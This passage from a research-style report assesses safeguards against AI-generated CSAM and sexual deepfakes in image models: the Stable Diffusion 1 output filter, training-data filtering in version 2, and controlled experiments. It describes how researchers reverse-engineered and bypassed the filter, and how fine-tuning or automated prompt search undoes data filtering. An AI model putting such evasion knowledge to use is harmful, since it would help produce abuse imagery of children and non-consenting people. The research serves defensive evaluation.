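Pfefferkorn's original letter was also wrong, based on the information then available, in describing all 380,000 reports as matches to known CSAM of real victims. She corrected this in her update after considering Amazon's remark about false positives. Amazon's later review implies that only about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned CSAM of any kind, if the rate for the whole year also held for the first half.

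Her conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM is harder to assess. It relied partly on McNulty's remark that companies other than Amazon had sent AI-related reports in "really, really small volumes". Yet excluding Amazon's reports, there were 105,000 in the first half of 2025, more than the total for 2024, and about 400,000 in the full year. AI-related reports therefore rose steeply, though many do not concern generated images. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, also warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge in AI-generated CSAM, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

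The checkbox on reports exaggerated the amount of AI-generated material in 2025, but companies' labels on individual files can make the problem look smaller than it is. From 2023 to 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

NCMEC now describes the material Amazon reported finding in training data as "potential CSAM", but still counts Amazon's reports among the year's 1.5 million AI-related reports. In June 2026, Sen. Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking NCMEC in a letter to define when a report has a "generative AI nexus".

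## Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, a removable filter and a filtered training set

Amazon and LAION searched their data for illegal images, while Stability AI also removed legal ones. The first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, came out in August 2022. It was trained on data that included adult images, and its main safeguard was an output filter that checked each finished picture. For the second version, released that November, Stability AI removed most of the adult images from the training data. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B and came out about three months apart, so they allow a rough comparison of the two safeguards in ordinary use, although Stability AI changed other things at the same time.

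### How the version 1 filter worked

Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released it publicly 12 days later. According to *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022), the developers added the safety filter only three days before the public release. The filter had no documentation, so Rando and colleagues worked out its design from the published code.

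The filter relies on CLIP, the OpenAI model that LAION had used to match pictures with their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a picture's vector is usually close to that of a phrase describing it. The developers chose 17 unwanted concepts, ran a phrase for each through CLIP and stored the vectors. When Stable Diffusion finishes a picture, the filter computes the picture's vector and compares it with all 17.

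The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of the vector. Write *E*(*x*) for the vector of picture *x*, *c*ᵢ for the vector of concept *i* and τᵢ for that concept's threshold. The filter replaces the picture with a black one if

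cos(*E*(*x*), *c*ᵢ) > τᵢ for any concept *i*.

The filter also has three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. When a picture is close to one of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 unwanted concepts, so it blocks a picture with a child in it more readily. Being close to a special care concept isn't enough by itself to get a picture blocked.

In an invented example, a filter has two unwanted concepts, one special care concept and vectors of only three numbers. The picture's vector is (2, 1, 2). Every vector has length 3, so the cosine between any two is their dot product divided by 9.

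| Stored vector | Cosine with the picture | Normal threshold | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted concept 1: (2, 2, 1) | (4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 9 = 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Unwanted concept 2: (−1, 2, 2) | (−2 + 2 + 4) ÷ 9 = 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Special care concept: (2, −1, 2) | (4 − 1 + 4) ÷ 9 = 0.78 | 0.70 | none |

With the normal thresholds, the picture would pass, because 0.89 is below 0.90. But its similarity to the special care concept is 0.78, above the threshold of 0.70, so the filter switches to the lower thresholds. 0.89 is above the lower threshold of 0.85, so the filter blocks the picture.

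### What the filter missed

The developers published the 17 vectors but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues ran lists of words through CLIP until the vectors matched, and recovered 15 of the phrases exactly and the other two very nearly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, so the filter let through violence and gore. It did so even when the victim was a child, because the special care rule only tightens the thresholds for sexual concepts. The filter also allowed realistic pictures of real people in invented scenes, since it could block a deepfake only for sexual content.

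The developers told the team that they had hidden the phrases to spare users explicit language. The researchers thought this reason was fair, but that the secrecy did more harm than good. Someone building an app for children on top of Stable Diffusion, for example, had no way to know that the app needed a separate filter for violence.

The filter also made mistakes with sexual images. CLIP summarises a whole picture in one vector, so an explicit element may hardly affect the score if the picture contains many other things. In one of the team's tests, explicit images got past the filter about half the time. The filter also blocked 8 of 15 harmless swimwear pictures of Donald Trump, but none of the equivalent pictures of Joe Biden or of an unnamed man or woman, apparently because CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the unwanted concepts.

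*UnsafeBench* (2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, measured the filter's accuracy on sexual content with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*) and is 1 for a perfect detector. The filter scored 0.833 on real images and 0.727 on AI-generated ones, the only kind it was meant to check. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.727 would mean that the filter missed 27% of sexual images and that 27% of the images it flagged were not sexual.

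These figures apply only when the filter is on. The filter was separate software that ran after the model made a picture, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. Version 1 also came with a licence and a user agreement. Stability AI had run a beta test, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the test covered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They concluded that none of these measures was a substantial barrier to misuse.

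The filter still had some value for people who left it on, such as the operators of a website built on the model. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) found that it raised too many false alarms for research on image editing but considered it suitable for warning users and withholding images. It could prevent deliberate misuse, though, only if the person misusing the model left the filter on. Rando and colleagues argued in October 2022 that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter. Stability AI released a model trained this way the following month.

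### Removing adult images before training

LAION had already used a classifier to score the images in its dataset for adult content. According to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a study of hateful content in the data, the classifier takes an image's CLIP vector and returns a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). LAION reported that it correctly classified 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled images. The version 1 output filter and the version 2 data filter both depended on CLIP, so they may have made some of the same errors.

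Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the classifier's cut-off as 0.1 and calls it conservative. The company discarded images that scored higher, including many that the classifier rated much closer to safe than unsafe. It then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining images for 1.4 million steps, and afterwards trained it further for larger images.

Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 but kept images of children. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, defended the change as a child-protection measure. The Decoder's *stable diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports his argument that none of his critics could explain why anyone should publish a model trained on both. The 2024 industry principles later adopted the same reasoning.

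Many users were angry. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community for making adult images, objected that nobody restricts what an artist can draw with a brush. Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the new model on adult images themselves. He was right, which meant the safeguard could not stop users from training the model to make such images.

### Why version 2.1 loosened the filter

The strict cut-off also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the new dataset had improved the model's pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

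An earlier LAION classifier shows how this can happen. When Schuhmann and colleagues tested it on 5,000 images, it caught 96.45% of the adult ones but wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. At those rates, if 30 pictures in a set of 1,000 were adult, it would remove 29 of them along with 77 harmless pictures. Stability AI used a different classifier, but it also chose a cut-off that favoured removing too much. The wrongly removed pictures were presumably not a random sample, since a photograph of someone on a beach looks more like an adult image than a photograph of a cathedral does.

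Version 2.1 followed within weeks. According to its model card, *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, Stability AI trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the cut-off at 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps with the cut-off at 0.98. At 0.98, the filter removed only images that the classifier scored as almost certainly adult. Stability AI described this setting as "less aggressive" but said it still removed adult content.

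Raising the filter's threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 covered most of the scale. Some adult images must have scored between the two values and returned to the data, but Stability AI has not published how many or said whether it tried a threshold in between, such as 0.5. Version 2.1 was trained for far more steps on the strictly filtered data than on the looser selection, so its behaviour doesn't show what a model trained entirely with the looser filter would do.

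### What people made with each version

CivitAI is a website where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Kamachee and colleagues searched the site for three terms that label adult content and counted the adult models built on each version, to find out whether filtering the training data had affected misuse. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| On CivitAI | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 ÷ version 2 |
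|---|---|---|---|
| Image results for the three adult terms | at least 179,345 | 128 | at least 1,401 |
| Adult models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Adult models for each other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| Other models | about 75,700 | about 930 | about 81 |

The first count is a minimum because one of the version 1 searches reached the site's limit of 100,000 displayed results per search. The version 2 counts include version 2.1 and its derivatives.

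The researchers call this an empirical success for data filtering, but version 2 was also less popular, which accounts for much of the gap. People built about 81 times as many ordinary models on version 1 as on version 2 (last row). If adult models had followed the same pattern, the site would have had about 460 of them for version 2, but it had 186. After adjusting for popularity, the difference in adult models shrinks from 199-fold to about 2.5-fold.

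This correction may go too far, because the filter could have made version 2 unpopular. The researchers quote a Reddit user saying that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Others may have left because version 2 drew people badly, which was also a result of the filter. A few forum posts aren't enough to estimate how many people left for either reason, and some users probably stayed with version 1 just because their tools worked with it. The filter's effect on the number of adult models could therefore be anywhere from modest to very large.

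The gap in images is harder to explain by popularity. With an 81-fold difference, we would expect about 2,200 adult results for version 2, but the searches found 128. However, there is no count of ordinary images to check this against, and the number of images may not rise in proportion to the number of models. The searches also found only images that matched the three terms.

These counts all cover adult content in general, which Kamachee and colleagues used as a proxy for NCII because searching for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems. Some of the adult images are cartoons, and many don't show real people. A model that is bad at generating nudity is presumably also bad at generating sexual deepfakes, but we can't tell from these counts how many deepfakes the filter prevented.

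In 2024, the models offenders preferred for making AI-generated CSAM were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that, Thorn notes, had extra training on adult images. Version 2 had been available for two years, and offenders could have given it the same training, but they stayed with version 1.5. This fits the idea that filtering the training data makes a model a worse starting point for abuse, but it also fits the explanation that most existing tools were for version 1.5.

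### The new text encoder

Version 2 also had a new text encoder, the part of the model that turns the user's words into numbers that guide the picture. It used LAION's OpenCLIP in place of the encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. If the new encoder represented sexual words or celebrities' names less well, users would have found version 2 worse at making sexual deepfakes even if the training images had not been filtered.

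In Stable Diffusion 2, the names of popular artists, which many users added to their prompts to get a certain style, stopped having the expected effect, although The Decoder reports that Stability AI had not singled out artists for removal. The new encoder was probably a cause, since a filter for adult content is unlikely to have had this effect. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* adds that the encoder, like the image model, was trained on a different selection of LAION data than users would have wanted. This makes the effects of the filter and the new encoder even harder to separate.

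Version 2.1's encoder handled ordinary captions about as well, on average, as version 1.4's. In *Disciplined Diffusion*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave both versions captions from a standard set of 25,000 images and used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the words. Version 1.4 scored 24.56 and version 2.1 scored 24.53. A general failure to understand requests is therefore an unlikely reason for version 2.1's unpopularity, but such an average could easily hide a weakness with particular names or subjects.

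Only retraining version 2 with the same encoder and no filter would settle the question cleanly. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that training the filtered model took 150,000 GPU-hours, and note that needing so much computation makes it hard to connect a particular change in the data with a particular change in ability. Researchers have since run controlled experiments with smaller models.

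### The same prompts on both versions

Another way to compare the versions is to give them identical prompts and count the explicit pictures. A version's popularity doesn't affect the results, but its encoder still does. Three teams used prompts from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion and that tend to produce inappropriate images. Schramowski also tried neutral prompts about the bodies of people from 50 countries.

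| Test | Version 1.4 | Version 2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues: images with exposed body parts, all 4,703 prompts | 796 | 417 (version 2.0) | 48% |
| Schramowski: share of inappropriate images, sexual prompts | 35% | 29% (version 2.0) | 17% |
| Schramowski: same measure, neutral prompts about bodies | 36% | 12% (version 2.0) | 67% |
| Zhang and colleagues: exposed body parts detected, 931 sexual prompts | baseline | version 2.1 | 47.5% |

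Version 2 could clearly still produce nudity. The results are hard to reconcile with the Reddit user's claim that it could make no adult content, and they show a much smaller difference between the two versions than the CivitAI counts do. One reason may be that people making sexual images care about quality. They would discard a badly drawn nude and go back to version 1, but a detector would still count it.

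The detectors also count things that are not explicit. Zhang and colleagues' categories include bare bellies and armpits, which a filter for adult content is not meant to remove. Schramowski combined a nudity detector with a second classifier that covers many kinds of offensive image and often flags harmless ones, which probably explains why the drop on sexual prompts was only 17%. The rate across all the I2P categories hardly changed, at 39% for version 1.4 and 40% for version 2.0. Those categories include hate, violence and self-harm, which the adult filter did not target.

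The largest reduction came with prompts that did not ask for nudity. Version 1.4 often added it anyway because of its training data. When Schramowski searched the English part of LAION-5B for the pictures closest to the same neutral phrases, an average of 22% showed nudity, and for Japan the share was over 90%. Filtering the data worked well against unrequested nudity but was less effective on the I2P prompts, many of which do ask for sexual content. The two nudity counts fell by only about half on those prompts.

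Zhang and colleagues also tested version 1's output filter, which removed 74.7% of the nudity detected on the 931 sexual prompts, compared with 47.5% for version 2.1's filtered training data. The gap was smaller on a set of 56,000 sexual prompts, at 72.9% and 66.4%. A company that runs the model on its own servers would therefore block more nudity with the old output filter than with version 2.1's filtered data, and could use both. The data filter is the better safeguard on a private computer, because the user can remove the output filter in moments but has to retrain the model to restore what the data filter took out.

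Stability AI itself does not seem to have combined the output filter with the filtered training set in its download. The change log of Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2*, the page that hosts the model, includes the entry "disable safety checker". In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on a programming forum, a user who ran an image bot complained that the filter seemed to be off by default and that no documentation explained how to restore it. People with no wish to misuse the model thus lost a safeguard that had worked for them. The missing filter also makes the low CivitAI counts for version 2 slightly more impressive, since a default output filter can't have kept them low.

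Gandikota and colleagues proposed a cheaper alternative to filtering, which was to fine-tune the finished version 1.4 to steer it away from nudity. This cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, far below version 2.0's 417. At its strongest setting, the method removed 92% of the nudity, but it also made the model worse at depicting ordinary objects, and a classifier's accuracy at recognising them fell by 34%. The team claimed that even someone with the weights could not get around the change. Kamachee and colleagues report that later work contradicts this for most methods of this type, because users can partly reverse them with a little more fine-tuning. None of the tests in the table measured how much work it takes to change a model after its release.

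### DALL-E 2, a closed model from the same year

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 four months before Stable Diffusion, with both data screening and an output filter. Its prompt filter blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, so it covered the identity of the person depicted, a part of NCII that neither version of Stable Diffusion addressed. Blocking celebrities' names can't protect people who aren't famous, but OpenAI also prohibited realistic pictures of real individuals. Before release, OpenAI had its staff and independent testers look for weaknesses. Users had to verify an email address and state how they intended to use the model.

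OpenAI disclosed no more than Stability AI did about what its filters blocked. Rando and colleagues criticised both companies for this, pointing out that a secret list can hide censorship as well as gaps. But outsiders could not reverse-engineer OpenAI's filter, as they had Stable Diffusion's, or switch it off.

The lack of evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make NCII at scale is encouraging, but it doesn't show which safeguards mattered. It is also weaker evidence of limited misuse than it seems, because outsiders had much less to find than with Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's misuse left public traces on sites like CivitAI, where people shared adapted models, whereas DALL-E 2 users could not download the model to adapt and share it.

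OpenAI could also update its safeguards as problems came up, and each update applied to every user at once. Stability AI could only publish a better-screened model and hope that people would switch to it. People who wanted adult images already had version 1 on their computers and had no reason to switch.

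## Experiments that train models on filtered data

Training models that differ only in their data shows a filter's effect more clearly than comparing Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. Creţu and colleagues did this in December 2025 to test the recommendation to keep children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. They removed images of children rather than the sexual content because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct" and therefore easier to filter.

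The developers of an earlier image model removed pictures of people from its training data and then could not get it to draw a person. Creţu's team asked whether removing only pictures of children would be enough.

### How many children the detectors missed

The team counted any depiction of someone under 18 as a child, including drawings and pictures that show only part of a body. They tested more than 20 automatic detectors on hand-labelled samples from two public datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face. Some detectors used the caption, some used the image and some used both. The table shows the best detector of each kind on the CC3M sample of 10,000 pictures of people.

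| The detector uses | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

Checking both the caption and the image found the most children, since a caption may mention a child that the image software misses. But this combined detector also flagged more than a third of the pictures without a child. The best recall on the LAION-Face sample was 92.4%.

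Good detectors are also slow. The best methods would take between 10 and 476 years to check two billion pictures one at a time. A developer with many processors can divide up the work, but some commercial services limit how fast a customer can send pictures. Running the most accurate method on LAION-Face would have taken an estimated 33 years and cost $23,400, so the team used a cheaper one that found 87.3% of the children.

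The chosen filter removed more than a quarter of each dataset. By the team's estimates, it still left about 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, or roughly 0.6% and 2% of the remaining images. The main experiment therefore tests a far-from-perfect filter that a developer could realistically use today.

### Measuring difficulty in requests

The researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on each dataset, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1. Both models in a pair started from the same random values and processed their pictures in the same order.

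The team could not test the models on actual CSAM, so it asked them for "a child wearing glasses", with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether they look like a child. The team generated 2,400 images and recruited 1,135 people online to rate them on a seven-point scale, from very confident that the image didn't show a child wearing glasses to very confident that it did. A request counted as successful if the rater was at least slightly confident that it did.

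The team measured difficulty as the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. Setting the earlier formula for at least one success in *n* requests, 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*, to at least 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − *r*).

| Chance that one request succeeds (*r*) | Requests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

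At *r* = 0.5, four requests give 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75%, which is just too low, and five give 96.9%. For small values of *r*, the number of requests needed is close to 3 ÷ *r*, so to make the user send ten times as many requests, a safeguard has to make each one ten times less likely to succeed.

The formula assumes that the requests are independent. This is reasonable for the user Creţu and colleagues imagined, who picks a new request at random each time, but it fails for someone who repeats the same one. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, gave 1,000 sexual prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and found nudity in 24% of single images. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce nudity, five tries would have produced it for 75% of the prompts. The measured figure was 52%, presumably because some prompts nearly always succeed and others almost never do. A developer measuring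 how often a model produces unwanted content should therefore test many different requests, not just repeat a few.

### What the filtered models could still draw

| Model | Requests needed, CC3M | Requests needed, LAION-Face | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, with an automated search for better requests | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
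| Filtered, then fine-tuned on children | baseline + 1 | same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

The filtered models were clearly worse at drawing a child wearing glasses, but not by enough to matter to a determined user. Needing 12 requests corresponds to a success rate of about 23% per request. The automated search reduced the number of requests further, to 9 and 7, but these counts exclude the many images generated during the search, which the provider of a closed model would have had a chance to notice.

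The model trained on the larger dataset, LAION-Face, needed fewer requests. The researchers take this as a sign that filtering would be even less effective for commercial models, which train on billions of pictures. This is plausible, since more pictures of children remain after filtering a larger dataset, and training on more data produces a more capable model. But two datasets are weak evidence for a trend, and LAION-Face also differed in that its filter had lower recall and all its pictures contained faces.

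Children in the filtered models' images looked seven or eight years older on average. This is the filter's largest visible effect, but it has limited legal significance because sexual images of a 15-year-old are also CSAM.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary, lawful pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection. This took minutes, whereas training each model had taken five days, so filtering did not make the models nearly as hard to modify as to train from scratch. The team also adapted the models to depict particular children, using three child actors who became famous after the datasets were collected. Filtering made no significant difference here, although only five raters judged these images and they could have missed a small effect.

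The researchers also tested whether a perfect filter would do better. They couldn't remove every child from a large dataset, so they used something that an existing model had certainly never seen, a Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4. No prompt produced the character, even with detailed descriptions. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. To rule out help from the Spanish word for "kitten" in the character's name, they repeated the test with a meaningless name, and 85 of 100 images succeeded.

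Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out images of children offers "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". The claim about open-weight models is well supported for the models they tested, but the claim about closed-weight models depends on how good the detectors are. The Pokémon test suggests that a closed model might be quite secure if its developer could remove a concept completely. Children would be a harder case because a model might learn roughly what they look like from pictures of adults.

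### What the glasses can and cannot prove

The experiment gives stronger evidence when a safeguard fails than when it seems to work. If a filtered model easily draws a child in glasses, a developer has no good reason to assume that the same filter would prevent CSAM. But even if a better filter made the glasses test hard, the model might still be able to produce CSAM, because users could find requests or modifications that the researchers had not tried. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their count of requests. Offenders may be willing to spend days on a task and share the cost of computing, so it's unclear how many requests would deter them.

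Glasses are probably easier to draw than sexual conduct because they are small and sit on a face, whereas CSAM can involve whole bodies and may not show a face at all. The experiments with coloured shapes described earlier found that models combine some pairs of concepts far more reliably than others, so the success rate for one pair does little to predict the rate for another.

The test also doesn't isolate the ability to combine concepts. Some of the children that the filter missed were presumably wearing glasses, so the models may have been trained on images of children with glasses. Removing all CSAM would give a developer stronger protection, because the model would have to combine children and sexual content without an example. But the tested models were small and trained on little data by commercial standards, and a better model may combine concepts more easily. These differences have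 opposite effects, so the figure of 12 requests isn't a reliable estimate for CSAM.

The experiment removed only one of the two concepts. A developer could remove both children and sexual content, and a user would then have to restore both. These studies did not measure how much harder that would be.

### Damage to ordinary pictures

Filtering out pictures of children also removed the other things in those pictures. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face became much worse at drawing playgrounds. The model trained on filtered CC3M did not get significantly worse, probably because many CC3M pictures have no people in them, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

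Filtering also changed how the models depicted adults. When prompted for a mother, the filtered models produced women who looked older than those from the unfiltered models, by about 12 years on CC3M and 9 years on LAION-Face. The filtered LAION-Face model also produced more paintings and other stylised images of mothers and women. Raters found mothers slightly easier to recognise in the filtered CC3M model's images, perhaps because children no longer obscured them.

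A standard measure of image quality mostly failed to detect these changes. It averages over thousands of pictures, so it can stay the same while a few subjects get worse. Filters that wrongly flagged fewer pictures fixed some of the problems on LAION-Face but caused new ones on CC3M, including fewer playgrounds, so better precision alone doesn't solve the problem. The researchers expect a larger dataset to make the missing subjects easier to draw, but the women and mothers in it would still be an unrepresentative sample.

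### Varying the share of unsafe images

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, varied the amount of unsafe training material, whereas Creţu's team compared a filter with no filter. They labelled about eight million AI-generated pictures using LlavaGuard, a classifier whose definition of "unsafe" has nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and hate. They trained the same model on seven mixtures of these pictures and had each version generate 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

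| Unsafe share of training images | Training images | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.94 million | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.24 million | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.64 million | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% |
| 1.2% | 100,000 | 23.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% |

Training on more unsafe images led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect shrank as the share of unsafe images grew. Raising that share from zero to 1.2% increased the rate of unsafe outputs by 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% increased the rate by only one. A developer with a lot of unsafe training material may therefore see little benefit from removing half of it, and may need to remove nearly all of it to see a larger one.

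The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. The datasets in the second and last rows of the table contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the model trained on one million images produced more unsafe outputs than the model trained on eight million. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so training on the smaller dataset also repeated each unsafe image more often. To test whether this repetition explained the difference, the team trained a model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its rate of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%, which supports the share as the cause.

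Removing the unsafe training images cut nudity from 4.5% of all outputs to 2.7%, a reduction of about 40%, and cut sexual content by a quarter. The nudity result is similar to the drop of almost half that researchers found between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 with identical prompts. Replacing only the text encoder also reduced unsafe outputs. In the model trained without unsafe images, 16.6% of outputs were unsafe with its normal encoder, 14.7% with CLIP's and 9.6% with a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe concepts. Stability AI also changed the encoder between versions 1.4 and 2.0, which could account for part of the difference between them.

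On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe, regardless of its training data. Filtering had reduced unrequested nudity in Stable Diffusion, but that test used neutral prompts about people's bodies, and the model's training images came from the open web.

To find out why a model trained without unsafe images still produced so many, the researchers first checked whether LlavaGuard had missed some in the training data. They trained another model only on pictures that four classifiers all labelled safe, and the rate of unsafe images fell only to 13.6%. Training on real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed raised it to 23.1%. They conclude that the model probably combines harmless things into unsafe pictures, which would fit the results on children and glasses.

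This safeguard also weakened when the team fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe. The rate for the model with no unsafe training images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost as high as the 26.6% for the model whose original training data included 1.2% unsafe images, possibly because fine-tuning made the pictures more realistic in general, including the unsafe ones.

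### How far to trust automated judges

Creţu's team had people judge the images, while Friedrich and colleagues relied on four classifiers, which disagreed widely. One was the output filter from Stable Diffusion 1.

| Classifier | Training images flagged | Outputs flagged, 0% model | Outputs flagged, 1.2% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 12.8% | 9.2% | 11.0% |
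| ShieldGemma | 1.7% | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's output filter | 2.4% | 9.2% | 12.0% |

LlamaGuard-3 flagged ten times as many training images as LlavaGuard but only about half as many outputs, so the absolute rates depend heavily on the choice of classifier. The comparison between models is more trustworthy, because all four classifiers flagged 16% to 23% fewer outputs from the model trained on filtered data.

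Classifiers can also mistake badly generated images for unsafe ones. When models trained without unsafe images were a quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged about 30% of their images, roughly twice the final rate. It probably mistook some distorted bodies for injuries, since a partly trained model is unlikely to be better than a finished one at depicting violence or nudity. If so, part of the 16.6% may be failed images, and the evidence that the model combines harmless concepts into unsafe ones is weaker than it seems.

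The average rate also varied with the random starting values used in training, from 14.5% to 19.3% for models trained without unsafe images. Across five such models it was 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for models trained with the original 1.2%, so the difference of about 4 points remained.

None of these rates measures illegal content. The researchers could not legally train or test on CSAM, and the classifiers can't judge consent. The study supports filtering as a way to reduce unsafe images in general without losing quality on standard tests. However, those tests rely on averages, like the one that hid most of the changes to mothers and playgrounds.

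### Text models that never learned a subject

Filtering has worked much better for text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data without documents about biology that could help someone cause harm. Their strict filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed from the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

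The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The team tested them on harmless questions closely related to the dangerous knowledge. Many of the multiple-choice questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers left out items that other models could answer without reading the question, and added a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

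The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on relevant scientific papers. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, whereas fine-tuning on harmless data had made Friedrich's image models considerably less safe.

The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if it was included with the question. Another safeguard, added after training, made this harder, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. The researchers also admit that 10,000 steps is not much computation. They think the greater obstacle is obtaining good material to train on. The documents and questions they used, which are fairly harmless, had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to produce.

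### Why knowledge is easier to remove than a visual concept

The availability of training material is probably one of the main reasons for the difference. Restoring specialist knowledge requires accurate documents that may be rare and that only an expert can write or select, whereas ordinary pictures of children and lawful pictures of nude adults are widely available.

Specialist facts are also hard to derive from other facts. A language model trained on a lot of general biology still can't infer the result of a particular experiment. An image model may be able to generate CSAM without having trained on any, because it can combine things it learned from separate images. Removing only CSAM from image data is therefore a weaker safeguard than removing a scientific subject from text. Removing all images of children or all nudity would be more comparable, but both appear in an enormous number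 of images.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related distinction between knowledge and general tendencies. They examined language models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to fine-tune for misuse than models trained on unfiltered data. They hypothesize that a model can learn to be insulting from very little data because this requires no precise information. Their hypothesis was about text. Drawing a child seems to fall in between, since it takes some visual knowledge, but very little of that knowledge is rare.

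A modest success rate is also much more useful to someone generating images than to someone asking technical questions. A person can see at once whether any of 12 images is what they wanted, but may have no idea which of 12 different answers to a technical question is correct. A filter therefore has to push an image model's success rate far lower to have the same effect.

Some of the contrast may come from differences in experimental design. O'Brien's team measured average scores on a test, while Creţu's measured the chance of at least one success in several tries. The models, filters and amounts of fine-tuning also differed. No experiment has yet removed a fact and a visual concept from the same model and compared how easily each returns.

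Text filters also depend on finding nearly all the unwanted material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that filtering fails when developers identify only half of the harmful examples, and that good labels are hard to obtain at scale. Removing whole documents can also discard useful text, just as removing pictures of children also removes pictures of playgrounds. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this by filtering individual tokens and keeping the rest of the document. The nearest equivalent for images might be to hide part of a picture, but a model could still learn from the visible part.

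*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by adding training steps that made a language model worse at medical knowledge, which served as a harmless test case. In a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Developers couldn't lawfully use CSAM for such training, but they could try the method on children or nudity as separate concepts. This would deliberately make an image model worse at drawing one of them, so it might also damage ordinary pictures more than filtering does.

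## OpenAI's image and video generators, with checks before and after generation

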